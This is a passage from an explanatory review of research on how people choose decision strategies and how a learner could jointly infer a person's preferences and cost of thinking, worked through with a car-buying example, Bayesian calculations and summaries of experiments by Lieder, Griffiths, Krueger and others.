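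The person learns the coefficients u and t. Each u measures how much a feature adds to the strategy's expected payoff, and each t how much it adds to the time the strategy takes.

The car example shows why this helps with unfamiliar problems. With three attributes and n cars, LEX takes n readings and n − 1 comparisons, or 2n − 1 seconds at one second per operation. By the same count, WADD takes 9n − 1 seconds. A person who had tried both strategies on two, three and four cars could learn how each strategy's time grows with the number of cars, without knowing anything about mental operations. They could then predict that ten cars would take 19 seconds with LEX and 89 with WADD. At λ = 0.1, the extra 70 seconds lower WADD's net payoff by 7.0. Someone who remembered only each strategy's average payoff would not take the larger number of cars into account.

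In the model, the person learns the coefficients by Bayesian regression. They start with a vague belief about each coefficient, represented as a probability distribution. Each time they use a strategy, they update these distributions based on how long it took and what it earned. The model uses linear regression to predict times and monetary payoffs. When an answer can only be right or wrong, it uses logistic regression to predict the probability that the answer is right. The model also selects which features are worth using.

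The person also estimates λ from experience, by how fast they have been earning. In one version of the model, they start with the belief that a second is worth one point and hold it as firmly as if they had a minute of experience behind it. This gives

λ = (60 + points earned) / (60 + seconds elapsed).

Someone who has earned 1,440 points in four minutes estimates λ as 1,500/300, or 5 points per second, and should think for another ten seconds only if that will gain them more than 50 points. Someone who has earned nothing in that time estimates λ as 60/300, or 0.2 points per second, and should think for another ten seconds if that will gain them more than 2 points.

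A person who always used the strategy with the highest predicted VOC might never discover that another one was better. In Lieder and Griffiths' model, the person avoids this by Thompson sampling. They draw one value for each coefficient at random from their current beliefs, calculate every strategy's VOC with those values, and use the strategy with the highest VOC. Say they predict a VOC of 5.0 for LEX with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 4.6 for WADD, which they have hardly tried, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If both beliefs are bell-shaped, WADD has the higher VOC in about 38 percent of draws, so they will keep trying it. If practice leaves both predictions unchanged but shrinks both standard deviations to 0.1, they will use WADD about once in 400 decisions. An observer would see the person become more consistent over time even though what they valued hadn't changed.

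This spreads the hard part of the regress, finding out how well the strategies do, over all the problems the person has faced, but selecting a strategy still takes some arithmetic. With five features and two strategies, the person needs 20 multiplications to predict utilities and times, while using WADD on two cars takes only six. The selection therefore has to be much faster than deliberate thought, or it would take more time than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths argue that a small neural network could do it in a fraction of a second, based on how fast brain cells pass signals. This is a plausible estimate of what a brain could do, but they didn't measure how long people take to select a strategy.

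### The selection rule for the two cars

A much simpler rule is enough for the car example. It assumes that the person has finished learning, so that they know how much WADD gains on average and how long it takes. The probability that they use it is

P(WADD) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(kG − λ × extra time))).

Here G is the gain the person expects, before looking at the cars, from using WADD instead of LEX. If the two strategies pick different cars in two decisions out of five, and LEX's car is worse by 2.0 on average when they do, then G = 0.8. The extra time is 14 seconds, which counts as a loss of 1.4 at λ = 0.1. The stakes multiplier k scales up the consequences but not the mental work. For instance, k = 3 if the person plans to keep the car three times as long. The parameter β sets how reliably the person uses the strategy with the higher VOC, and is 2 in this example.

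| Stakes (k) | Expected gain from WADD | Extra cost | P(WADD) | P(person takes car A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 1.75 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The person switches strategies at k = 1.4/0.8 = 1.75. Below that they mostly use LEX and take car A, and above it they mostly use WADD and take car B. Their utility weights are the same throughout. If their time were worth twice as much, they would switch at k = 3.5.

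This is the same softmax rule, applied to strategies instead of cars, before the person knows what the cars are like. A person who knows only WADD's average gain of 0.8 will usually use LEX and take the worse car. If they could foresee WADD's gain of 3.0 on cars A and B, they would use WADD 96 percent of the time even at k = 1.

### How people compared with the model

Lieder and Griffiths first tested their model on sorting lists of numbers, where they could see which strategy people chose. They taught 100 people cocktail sort, which is fast for short or nearly ordered lists, and merge sort, which is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. Participants practised on 11 lists of up to 32 numbers. Then they said which procedure they would use for each of 18 lists of up to 64 numbers, knowing they would have to sort one of them.

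Participants chose merge sort for 82 percent of the long reversed lists, where it was faster, but for only 30 percent of the long nearly sorted lists and 27 percent of the short nearly sorted ones. Lieder and Griffiths counted participants as adaptive if they chose each procedure more often where it was faster, and 83 percent did, compared with the 70.5 percent the model predicted. SSL and RELACS failed because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, and both theories predicted that people would still prefer it on lists where it was much slower. SCADS, an older model that links strategies to types of problems, reached 59 percent when Lieder and Griffiths gave it categories designed for this task.

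This is good evidence that people use the features of a problem to choose a strategy. But both procedures always give a correctly sorted list, so participants only had to predict which was faster. Unlike the car buyer, they never had to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed.

That trade-off does arise in a 1988 experiment by Payne and colleagues. Participants chose among four gambles that had the same four possible outcomes but different payoffs. On some problems one outcome was much more likely than the rest (high dispersion), and on others all four were about equally likely. Participants had either 15 seconds or unlimited time. The four combinations of dispersion and time limit came in random order, with no feedback. Participants had to click to see each number, so the experimenters could measure what share of their time they spent on payoffs for the most probable outcome. Someone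 using WADD would spend 25 percent on that outcome, and someone using LEX or elimination by aspects could spend up to 100 percent. People concentrated more on the most probable outcome when dispersion was high and when time was short.

To simulate this, Lieder and Griffiths first trained their model on ten random examples of each of 144 kinds of problem. The model chose among the ten strategies on Payne and colleagues' list, assuming that each operation took one second and that time was worth $7 an hour. Time pressure raised the predicted use of fast rules by 29.69 percent and high dispersion raised it by 44.11 percent, both matching the direction of the human data. SCADS predicted almost no change, and SSL and RELACS could not predict any because they don't distinguish between kinds of problem.

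The effect of dispersion is more informative than the effect of a time limit. By the count used for the cars, WADD takes 47 seconds on four gambles with four outcomes, so nobody could finish it in 15. Payne and colleagues found in simulations that several heuristics were clearly more accurate than WADD under a time limit, and suggest this is partly because heuristics are further along when time runs out. Even a person who cares only about accuracy should therefore switch to a heuristic, so switching doesn't show that they dislike thinking. High dispersion leaves WADD just as feasible but makes it less useful. In Lieder and Griffiths' high-dispersion problems, each of the three most probable outcomes was at least four times as likely as the next. The most probable one therefore had at least 75 percent of the probability, and considering the other three would seldom change the choice.

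Two further experiments tested whether people learn how much to think. In the first, 100 people chose among gambles in three four-minute blocks and could skip any problem. On a quarter of the problems, every outcome was worth about 1,000 points, so a random click earned nearly as much as a careful choice. On the rest, either every outcome was bad, or the stakes were low (10 points either way) or high (1,000 either way). The best policy was to click at random on the 1,000-point problems and skip everything else, even the high-stakes problems, because working on those left less time for earning easy points. The share of problems on which people looked at any payoff fell from 37 percent to 19 percent. They earned more points per second, and their average earnings per decision did not change significantly. People changed less than the model predicted, partly because they had started out better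 than it did.

People could also have looked at less because they were bored, so Lieder and Griffiths ran the opposite experiment. Participants played a mixture of high-stakes and low-stakes games for two blocks, then the high-stakes games were removed, leaving the low-stakes games as the only way to win anything. Between the third and fifth blocks, the number of items people inspected rose from 4.97 to 6.42 on low-stakes problems and fell from 2.95 to 2.51 on games where they could only lose. Boredom does not easily explain this pattern. The effect was small, though, and the model predicted that people would inspect more information and engage with 20 to 30 percent more problems than they did. Lieder and Griffiths also excluded 57 of the 201 participants, mostly because they had not understood or remembered the payoffs, so the result describes attentive participants.

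The low-stakes games were the same at the end of this experiment as at the beginning, and only the alternatives had changed. So λ depends at least partly on the situation, and a learner can't estimate it once for a person and assume it will hold everywhere. People also don't always adjust to it well. *When time is money* reports experiments in which delay itself had a cost. People generally adapted, but under this time pressure they earned less when told to emphasize accuracy than when told to emphasize saving effort. The selection rule can't produce that pattern if people know G and λ.

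The most direct comparison between SSL and metareasoning uses a mixed environment. In the first version, Lieder and Griffiths (*When to use which heuristic*) had 120 people make 30 decisions about which of two companies should get a loan. The strategies take-the-best and WADD disagreed on every decision, and each was right half the time. Anyone who always used the same strategy, or who learned only which one worked better on average, would be right about 50 percent of the time. Participants were right 64.6 percent of the time but did not improve significantly. A second group of 100 people, given 100 decisions and clearer feedback, agreed with the right strategy 76.2 percent of the time, rising from 70.4 percent in the first ten decisions to 80.4 percent in the last ten.

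People again did better than every model, including metareasoning. They were right 73 percent of the time on the first decision, before they had any feedback, so they may have already known when each strategy works. Lieder and Griffiths also admit that people may have used a single strategy that handles both kinds of problem, so a high score on the task doesn't prove that they were switching between strategies.

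SSL fit better than metareasoning in one comparison, on Rieskamp and Otto's own data. Its Bayesian information criterion (a score for fit that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better) was 60.70, against 68.94 for metareasoning. Every problem in those environments favoured the same strategy, so there was nothing to gain from looking at features. Lieder and Griffiths warn against reading much into the gap, because both models assumed that people had only two strategies. But it suggests that SSL is a reasonable model of someone who repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, while modelling someone who faces varied decisions requires features.

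### What a learner needs to know under each account

If SSL is right, a learner can't interpret a choice without knowing the history behind it. In the five-decision run, a person whose values stay the same uses LEX with probability 0.40 at the start and 0.58 after four decisions. A learner who doesn't know about those four decisions could easily mistake the difference for a change in how much safety matters to the person. The learner has to observe the past payoffs or treat them as unknowns, along with the starting expectancies. Payoffs in the laboratory are amounts of money on a screen, but a car buyer's payoff is their satisfaction with their last car, which depends on the utility weights the learner is trying to infer.

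In its basic form, SSL also subtracts nothing for time, so a person may use LEX simply because it has worked, not to save effort. The learner could then infer nothing about λ from their use of LEX. A modeler can subtract a penalty for time from each payoff, as Lieder and Griffiths did in some of their comparisons, but the person would still store only the net result. If their time suddenly became more valuable, they would have to use each strategy again to find out that WADD was no longer worth the time. Under metareasoning, they predict time and payoff separately, so they could switch as soon as they knew their time had become more valuable. Lieder and Griffiths suggest a similar experiment, in which people learn the best trade-off and the experimenter then makes either speed or accuracy less valuable.

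Under metareasoning, the learner needs to know the features of the present problem and which of them the person uses. The person's history still matters while they are learning, but less as their predictions settle. The relevant features are hard to identify. Lieder and Griffiths chose a different set by hand for each task, which they list as a major limitation of the model. If the learner leaves out a feature the person relies on, such as how long they plan to keep the car, it will attribute a switch from A one day to B the next to noise or changing tastes.

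The utility weights also affect which strategy is worth using. If safety has nearly all the weight, LEX rarely picks the wrong car, so WADD rarely improves the choice. With G at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the car buyer wouldn't switch to WADD until k = 7. The strategy a person picks is therefore evidence about their utility weights as well as how much they value their time.

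## Checking that people switch strategies because of cost

If the person in the car example starts taking car B once the stakes pass k = 1.75, a learner can calculate their thinking cost. At that point, WADD's average gain of 1.4 equals the cost of its extra 14 seconds, so the cost per second is λ = 0.1. The calculation assumes that the person has at least two strategies, chooses between them for each decision, and does so by comparing accuracy with cost. If any of these assumptions is false, the learner still gets a value for λ, but it doesn't measure the person's thinking cost.

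Payne and colleagues, and later Lieder and Griffiths, showed that people search differently when the problem changes, as they would if they were weighing accuracy against time and effort. But these researchers mostly worked from a list of known strategies, so someone using a better, unlisted strategy would have seemed to be choosing badly.

### Computing the best strategy for each situation

Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, computed the best strategy directly instead of relying on the list. Their participants chose among six gambles, each with the same four possible outcomes. Participants could see how likely each outcome was, but all 24 payoffs were hidden. Revealing a payoff took a click and usually a fee. Each click stood in for a step of thought, so the experimenters knew at least part of the cost of thinking.

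Krueger and colleagues treated each choice as a series of smaller decisions. At every point, the person can uncover another payoff or stop and take the gamble that looks best so far. A gamble's expected value is

Σ p × payoff (outcomes seen) + Σ p × average payoff (outcomes not seen),

where p is the probability of each outcome. The best strategy is the rule for clicking and stopping that maximises the expected value of the gamble finally chosen, minus the fees.

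Suppose payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 75, and one outcome has a probability of 0.8. The first click shows that gamble 1 pays 100 for that outcome, which raises its expected value to 80. A second click, on the same outcome for gamble 2, helps only if the payoff is more than 100. This happens about 9 percent of the time, and the average improvement is 2.5 points. Someone who would choose a gamble right after the second click should make that click for a fee of 2 points but not for 4. If the standard deviation were 150, the average improvement would be 18 points.

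The full calculation must also account for later clicks, which makes it too large to solve exactly. Krueger and colleagues approximated it by scoring each possible click on a mixture of three quantities: the gain from choosing a gamble immediately after the click, the gain from learning everything about the clicked gamble, and the gain from learning everything about all the gambles. They then subtracted a cost. For each type of problem, a program tried 500 mixtures on 10,000 simulated decisions each and kept the best.

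The experiment had 2,368 participants, who made 20 decisions each. Each person saw only one of 50 versions of the task, which combined two levels of stakes, five levels of dispersion and five fees, from 0 to 8 points per click.

Krueger and colleagues sorted the computed solutions by which payoffs they uncovered and found four patterns. Two were familiar strategies, WADD and LEX applied to the most probable outcome. The other two were new. In one, the person looks only at the most probable outcome, as in LEX, but stops at the first gamble that pays enough. In the other, the person starts with the most probable outcome and then checks the second most probable one for the most promising gambles. People used all four, and sometimes chose at random without looking at anything.

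People also mostly changed strategy in the predicted direction. They stopped at the first good payoff more often when fees were higher and less often when stakes were higher. They used LEX more when one outcome was much likelier than the rest. The main exception was when the outcomes were about equally likely, where the model usually checked a second outcome but people often chose at random.

People reacted less to the stakes than to the fee, though. In the model, doubling the payoffs has the same effect on search as halving the fee, because only their ratio matters. Doubling the stakes changed the number of clicks by 0.11 standard deviations, while each halving of the fee between 8 points and 1 changed it by 0.25 to 0.32. The comparison is rough, because the figure for stakes pools all five fees and each person saw only one level of stakes. But if people underreact to stakes in general,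 the car buyer will keep using LEX past the point where they would switch under the selection rule, and the learner will overestimate λ.

### Too few clicks

On average, people uncovered 3.80 fewer payoffs per decision than the model and earned 57.1 percent as many points. Perhaps they searched less because, besides paying the fee, they had to move the mouse and think about each number. Krueger and colleagues calculated that charging the model an extra 2.1 points per click would make it search as little as people did. They then estimated how much of the gap in performance, leaving out fees, came from this extra burden and how much came from other sources.

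| Source of the gap | All participants | Without frequent random choosers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra cost per click | 23.0% | 15.2% |
| Not taking the best gamble, given what they had seen | 6.8% | 13.4% |
| Using the wrong strategy | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Carrying out the right strategy badly | 7.2% | 9.2% |

The last column leaves out 394 people who chose at random on more than half of their decisions. Excluding them lowered the estimated extra cost from 2.1 to 1.3 points per click. Some of these people may have found the task too much effort, but others may not have been paying attention. A learner that cannot represent inattention will attribute all their random choices to thinking cost, which here would have made the estimate about 60 percent higher.

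Fleig-Goldstein (2026) suggests that such gaps are a reason to build optimal models, because they can lead researchers to unknown constraints, which they then add to the next model. That can work, but an extra cost fitted to the missing clicks will always account for them, so it also needs to predict something else. This one explained less than a quarter of the gap in performance. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply gather less information than they should.

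The same problem was more serious in an earlier study with 200 participants and, apparently, no fee. In *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*, Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths (2017) set their model's cost at about 3 cents per click because that roughly matched how much people looked up, so the average amount of search couldn't test the model. The model could still be tested on how search changed with the stakes, and people did use simple heuristics more when the stakes were low.

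The versions of the later experiment in which clicks were free give better evidence that people have a cost of their own. The model nearly always used WADD in those versions, but people more often checked the most probable outcome and then a few others. They left exact information covered, even though uncovering it would have taken only effort. I would put more weight on this result than on the figure of 2.1, which depends on who is in the sample.

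*Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), the published version of this research, concludes that people generally make good use of limited cognitive resources, although their choice of strategy doesn't always fully exploit the situation. The assumption that strategies track accuracy minus cost is therefore roughly right for a population, but much weaker for a single decision. Agreement between people and the model on which of the four strategies to use was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

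### One adjustable process instead of several strategies

People who seem to switch strategies might instead be using a single strategy and changing how much evidence they require. In *Evidence accumulation in decision making* (2004), Lee and Cummins proposed that a person looks at one piece of information after another and stops when the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. With a very low threshold, they stop as soon as anything favours one option, as in take the best. With a very high threshold, they look at everything.

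For example, car A's lead on safety is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and car B's lead on comfort is worth 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. A person with a threshold of 0.5 stops after safety and takes A. With a threshold of 1, they go on to comfort, find B ahead by 1.6, and take B without looking at the price. If higher stakes raise the threshold, the person changes from A to B, just as they would if they switched from LEX to WADD.

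But the change takes less work. For comfort, the person reads two scores, subtracts, multiplies by the weight, adds the result to the running total and compares it with the threshold. At one second per operation, this takes 6 seconds instead of 14. If comfort alone accounts for the whole average gain of 0.8, a switch at k = 1.75 implies λ = 1.4/6, or about 0.23, which is more than twice the estimate from the two-strategy model.

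In *Re-visions of rationality?*, Newell (2005) argued for integrative models of this kind over a toolbox of separate heuristics. He thought psychologists had scant evidence for the toolbox when they first proposed it. Researchers can test the two accounts against each other by looking at when people stop looking for information. In the share-prediction experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, a third of participants always stopped at the first piece of information that favoured one share, as the take-the-best heuristic requires. Rieskamp reports that the others stopped there 70 percent of the time. They could have been switching between two strategies or using one process with a threshold that varied.

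The order in which people looked up information isn't enough to tell which strategy they used. Rieskamp points out that someone using WADD could also start with the most reliable information and stop once the rest could no longer change the answer.

Another test is whether people change how much evidence they use when the situation changes. In experiments that compared an adjustable threshold with separate strategies, each person tended to be consistent, but people differed a lot from one another, and the threshold model described this pattern better. This consistency is a bigger problem for the learner than whether people use one process or several. The learner can still infer someone's thinking cost from their threshold if they adjust it to the stakes, but if they keep the same threshold across decisions, it may reflect little more than personal style.

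Krueger and colleagues favour the view that people pick a strategy first and then carry it out. Their participants took 2.92 seconds before the first click and 0.81 seconds before each later one, and each extra second before the first click was associated with 0.62 fewer clicks. This fits their view, but participants also had to read the probabilities before they could click sensibly. The four patterns in the computed solutions are not evidence for a toolbox of strategies, because the model that produced them had no toolbox and only computed, one click at a time, whether to go on.

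Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch proposed a different single process, a network in which all the information is active at once. Each attribute supports some options and counts against others, and activation passes back and forth until the network settles on the most coherent interpretation. People then choose the option with the most activation. Decision time should therefore depend on how well the information agrees, not on how many operations a strategy takes. In *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing* (2008), they found that people could weigh all the information very quickly when it was visible. They argued that covered cells had slowed the search and so made people look more limited than they are.

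If they are right about the car buyer, counting operations is the wrong way to measure effort. Suppose weighing everything takes only 2 seconds longer than looking at safety. A switch at k = 1.75 would then imply λ = 0.7 per second, seven times the original estimate. A λ that high would suggest that the person ignored comfort and price for some reason other than effort. For gambles, *Do Losses Matter?* (2023) calls it an open question whether people take in an option as a whole or consider its attributes separately. So far, the click experiments can't settle this, because they require people to look at one thing at a time.

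### Habits that outlast their payoff

Even a person who has several strategies may keep using one out of habit. Bröder and Schiffer tested this in an experiment that Rieskamp later reanalyzed. Participants chose among three companies' shares, using four pieces of information about each. Every item they looked up reduced their gain by 4 percent. For the first 80 decisions, either take-the-best or WADD earned more. For half of the participants, the better strategy then changed for another 80 decisions, and half of these people got a hint that something had changed.

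Rieskamp classified most people as initially using the strategy that earned more, 79 percent where that was take the best and 58 percent where it was WADD. After the change, only 27 percent of the people who should have switched to WADD were using it, compared with 65 percent of those who should have switched to take the best. However, Bröder and Schiffer's own analysis, which included more compensatory strategies, found no switch to take the best.

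Bröder and Schiffer's explanation was that people work out a good strategy when a task is new and then follow it as a routine, without checking whether it is still a good one. Rieskamp thinks slow learning, as in SSL, is enough to explain the result. But his simulation learned too slowly. It took about 100 decisions beyond the end of the experiment for WADD to become the more likely choice, whereas people had already begun to change strategies before the experiment ended.

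The experiment may exaggerate how stubborn people are. Rieskamp notes that all three shares could pay similar amounts, so the feedback gave people little reason to learn. But the learner has the same problem whether the person is following a routine or learning slowly. If the car buyer is used to LEX and still uses it at k = 3, the learner infers that 14λ is more than 2.4, so λ is above 0.17. If they are used to WADD and still use it at k = 1, the learner infers that λ is below 0.06. The true value could be 0.1 in both cases. One check is to raise the stakes gradually and then lower them, because a person who responds only to cost should switch at the same point in both directions.

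Differences between people can mislead the learner too. Mata, Schooler and Rieskamp (2007), in *The Aging Decision Maker*, found that older adults looked up less information, took longer over it and used simpler strategies than younger adults, though both groups adapted to the task. Suppose an older car buyer needs two seconds per operation. WADD then takes them 28 seconds longer than LEX, and at λ = 0.1 they switch at k = 3.5. A learner who assumes one second per operation will estimate their λ at 0.2, mistaking slower thinking for a stronger dislike of thinking.

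### Ignoring information to be more accurate

A simple rule can also be the more accurate one, in which case a person would use it even if thinking were free. Gigerenzer and Brighton made this case in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). Someone who has to learn from experience how much each piece of information matters will get some of the weights wrong. The expected squared error of their predictions has three parts:

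error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias comes from leaving out something that matters, variance from estimating its weight badly, and noise from what nobody could predict. A simple rule has more bias but can have much less variance.

Suppose a buyer who has seen n cars is predicting how reliable another car will be, and the true weight of mileage is 0.3. If mileage has a standard deviation of 1 and everything else affecting reliability has a standard deviation of 2, the variance of the buyer's estimated weight is about 4/n. Ignoring mileage adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the average squared error, and using it adds about 4/n, so the buyer is better off ignoring mileage until they have seen about 44 cars.

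It is less clear how far this applies to preferences. Most research on take the best concerns questions with a right answer, such as which share will do better, where people have to learn the weights from data. The car buyer's utility weights are their own, so the buyer would have an accuracy-based reason to ignore comfort only if they were unsure how much they would come to care about it, or didn't trust the comfort scores. That could easily be true of somebody buying their first car. But these doubts can't explain why Krueger and colleagues' participants left so many payoffs covered, because those payoffs and their probabilities were exact.

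*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) extends the argument to people or machines that don't know how reliable their evidence is. In Bogdan's model, each new piece of information teaches the decision-maker something but also commits them more strongly to a view of how reliable their prior beliefs are, and that commitment carries a penalty. He proves that if very unreliable evidence is likely enough, the best policy is to stop after a limited number of the most valid cues. Under a further condition, this policy makes the same choices as the take-the-best heuristic. The result depends on accepting the penalty, which plays much of the role that effort plays in a resource-rational model.

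Bogdan tested the idea on seven language models rather than people. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points on questions such as one-off forecasts and ethical dilemmas, but did not lower it on control questions with definite answers. The effect was absent or reversed in the two weakest models. This supports the claim that more reasoning can make answers worse, but it is very indirect evidence about why a person would ignore the price of a car.

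If people choose a strategy for its accuracy rather than to save effort, the learner's estimate of λ could be wrong by any amount. Suppose the buyer doesn't trust the comfort and price scores. They then expect no gain from WADD, so they use LEX even though their λ is zero. A learner that takes the scores at face value still assumes a gain of 0.8. It infers that λ is above 0.06 if the buyer uses LEX at k = 1, and above 0.4 if they still use it at k = 7. Raising the stakes alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a person who has a strong habit or finds thinking very effortful would also keep using LEX. Making WADD easier would be more useful, for instance with a screen where the buyer enters their weights and sees the totals. A buyer who had been saving effort should start using the totals, while one who distrusts the scores would have no reason to.

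## Inferring values and thinking costs together

If the car buyer passes these checks, the learner can treat their switch from car A to car B as a response to cost. But to calculate λ from the switch, the learner also needs the buyer's average gain from thinking harder, which depends on the utility weights it is trying to find. The learner therefore has to estimate the weights and the thinking cost from the same choices, which is called joint inference.

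### The joint model

The learner can't see which strategy the buyer used, so it adds up the probabilities of all the ways the choice could have come about:

P(choice | w, λ, β) = Σ P(strategy s | w, λ, β) × P(choice | s, w).

Here w are the utility weights, and the sum runs over the strategies on the learner's list. The first factor is the probability of selecting the strategy, given by the selection rule, and the second is the probability that the selected strategy yields the observed choice. LEX always yields car A, and WADD with the buyer's true weights always yields car B, so at k = 1 the probability of A is 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 0 = 0.77. For a series of choices, the learner multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the buyer selects a strategy afresh each time and has finished learning how well the strategies work.

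Scheibehenne and colleagues' toolbox model also sums over strategies, but the researcher fits its strategy probabilities to the data as free parameters. In the joint model, the weights, the thinking cost and the sensitivity β determine these probabilities.

The weights enter this formula twice. They determine which car WADD picks and which attribute LEX looks at first. They also determine how much the buyer loses by picking the wrong car, and so how much accuracy is worth to the buyer. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) makes this second role explicit by measuring a strategy's benefit in the agent's own utility for the outcomes of its decisions.

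To see what the second role adds, the learner needs to know how G, the average gain from using WADD instead of LEX, depends on the weights. Suppose that in two choices out of five, the safer car leads by one point on safety and trails by five points on both comfort and price, and that in the other three it is better on everything. If w now stands for the weight on safety alone, WADD gains 5(1 − w) − w = 5 − 6w in the first kind of choice and nothing in the second. On average,

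G = 0.4 × (5 − 6w),

or zero once w passes 5/6. A weight of 0.5 gives the familiar G = 0.8. With λ = 0.1 and β = 2, the model predicts the following for cars A and B.

| Weight on safety | Car that WADD picks | G | P(A) at k = 1 | P(A) at k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | B | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | B | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | A | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Buyers with weights of 0.5 and 0.75 would choose the same car as each other if both used LEX or both used WADD. If the learner used G = 0.8 for everyone, it couldn't tell them apart with these two cars. The first two rows differ only because the buyers use WADD at different rates. **How hard someone thinks is therefore evidence about what they value**, as long as the selection rule is right.

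The learner also needs to know what sort of choices the buyer is used to, because G is an average over those choices. A buyer who usually sees cars that differ little on comfort and price would have a smaller G, even with the same weights.

### Strict priority or shortcut?

The learner can now compare the two explanations for choosing car A. In the first, the buyer gives safety strict priority and chooses A at any stakes, apart from errors in 5 percent of choices. In the second, the buyer has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and takes shortcuts, with λ = 0.1 and β = 2. The learner starts with even odds, then sees the buyer choose A three times at k = 1 and B once at k = 3.

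| Observation | Probability under strict priority | Probability under weights plus shortcuts | Updated probability of strict priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | | 50% |
| A at k = 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 55% |
| A at k = 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 60% |
| A at k = 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 65% |
| B at k = 3 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 10% |

Three choices of A have a probability of 0.95³ = 0.857 under strict priority and 0.7685³ = 0.454 under the shortcut reading (0.7685 is the unrounded 0.77). With even prior odds, the probability of strict priority is 0.857/(0.857 + 0.454), or about 65 percent. The choice of B has a probability of 0.05 under strict priority and 0.88 under the shortcut reading. Multiplying 0.857 and 0.454 by these probabilities gives 0.043 and 0.400, so the probability of compensatory weights is now 0.400/0.443, or about 90 percent.

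Each choice of A at k = 1 shifts the odds towards strict priority by a factor of only 1.24, because someone who takes shortcuts would probably have chosen A too. The one choice of B at k = 3 shifts the odds the other way by a factor of nearly 18, enough to cancel about 13 of the earlier choices. If the buyer had chosen A again at k = 3, the probability of strict priority would have risen to 94 percent.

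This result depends heavily on the 5 percent error rate, because under strict priority the choice of B can only be an error. With an error rate of 20 percent, the probability of compensatory weights would end at 80 percent, and with 1 percent it would end at 98 percent. The learner also assumed specific values for the weights, λ and β on the shortcut reading, which it wouldn't know in practice.

### Estimating the weights and the cost

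When the weights and the thinking cost are unknown, the learner first chooses a prior for each unknown. Thinking cost and sensitivity must be positive, and nobody knows in advance whether λ is nearer 0.01 or 1, so it makes sense to define their priors on a log scale, where going from 0.05 to 0.1 is the same size step as going from 0.1 to 0.2.

The prior on the weights needs more care, because a uniform prior over all sets of three weights that sum to 1 nearly rules out a strict priority. With whole-number scores out of ten, a one-point lead on safety outweighs any possible deficit on comfort and price once the weight on safety exceeds 10/11. The uniform prior gives such weights a probability of (1/11)², or about 0.8 percent. A learner who takes strict priority seriously should therefore include it as a separate hypothesis with its own prior probability, as the example did.

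The learner then applies Bayes' rule to every combination of values. In this example, it considers two weights on safety, 0.5 and 0.75, and three thinking costs, and it starts with all six combinations equally likely. β is fixed at 2 to keep the table small. For a weight of 0.75 and λ = 0.05, the probability of A at k = 1 is 0.731 and of B at k = 3 is 0.450, so the four choices together have a probability of 0.731³ × 0.450 = 0.176. Repeating this for the other combinations and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior, the learner's probabilities after seeing the choices.

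| | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of 0.5 | 8% | 36% | 27% | 71% |
| Weight of 0.75 | 16% | 12% | 1% | 29% |
| Total | 24% | 48% | 28% | 100% |

The totals suggest a weight of 0.5 and a λ of 0.1, but the cells show that the two estimates depend on each other. If the weight is 0.75, the most likely λ is 0.05. Someone with that weight has little to gain from WADD, so if they used it at k = 3, they probably don't find thinking very costly. Reporting the weight and the cost separately would hide this dependence. More choices narrow the posterior only if they help distinguish the effect of the weight from that of the thinking cost.

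The case against strict priority is also weaker when the learner doesn't know the weights and the cost. If the learner gives strict priority half the prior probability and divides the other half equally among the six combinations, the same four choices raise the probability of compensatory weights to 81 percent instead of 90. This is because some of the six combinations predict the choices badly, which lowers the average probability the six give to those choices.

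The learner can still give useful advice from a posterior this spread out. Car B is better than A by 3.0 for a buyer with a weight of 0.5 and by 1.0 for one with a weight of 0.75, so the learner can recommend B to a compensatory buyer without knowing which weight is right. That advice would be wrong only for a buyer with a strict priority.

Four choices are very few, and a learner with data on many buyers can pool them. In a hierarchical model, each person has their own weights and λ, and the learner also estimates the average and spread of these numbers in the population. People with little data of their own then get estimates closer to the average. Say λ averages 0.1 across buyers with a standard deviation of 0.03, and one buyer's choices point to 0.2 with a standard error of 0.06. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the learner weights each number by one over its variance:

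(0.1/0.03² + 0.2/0.06²) / (1/0.03² + 1/0.06²) = 0.12.

The correction removes most of this buyer's apparent dislike of thinking. This is sensible if the 0.2 came from chance, but it understates the thinking cost for a buyer who really is unusual.

The grid of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. With 20 values for each of four parameters (two free weights, λ, and β), the grid for one person has 160,000 combinations, which a computer can check easily. For hundreds of people with linked estimates, there would be far too many combinations to check, so the learner would have to draw samples from the posterior instead.

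### Choice models that mix strategies

Economists and marketing researchers have been fitting sums over strategies for decades, though without deriving the strategies from their cost. Swait and Adamowicz (2001), in *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice*, let the complexity of a choice determine how likely people are to be in each of several hidden decision states. An earlier version, *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection* (1997), sets out the model in detail. The probability of a choice is

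P(choice) = Σ P(state s) × P(choice | state s),

and each state has its own set of taste weights, which feed into a softmax rule.

They measured complexity by entropy, which is low when one option is clearly best and high when many are about equally attractive. A choice among three equally attractive options has an entropy of 1.10, and a choice where one option is certain to be chosen has an entropy of zero. The probability of each state depends on the entropy of the current choice and on the total entropy of the person's earlier choices, which is used as a proxy for fatigue.

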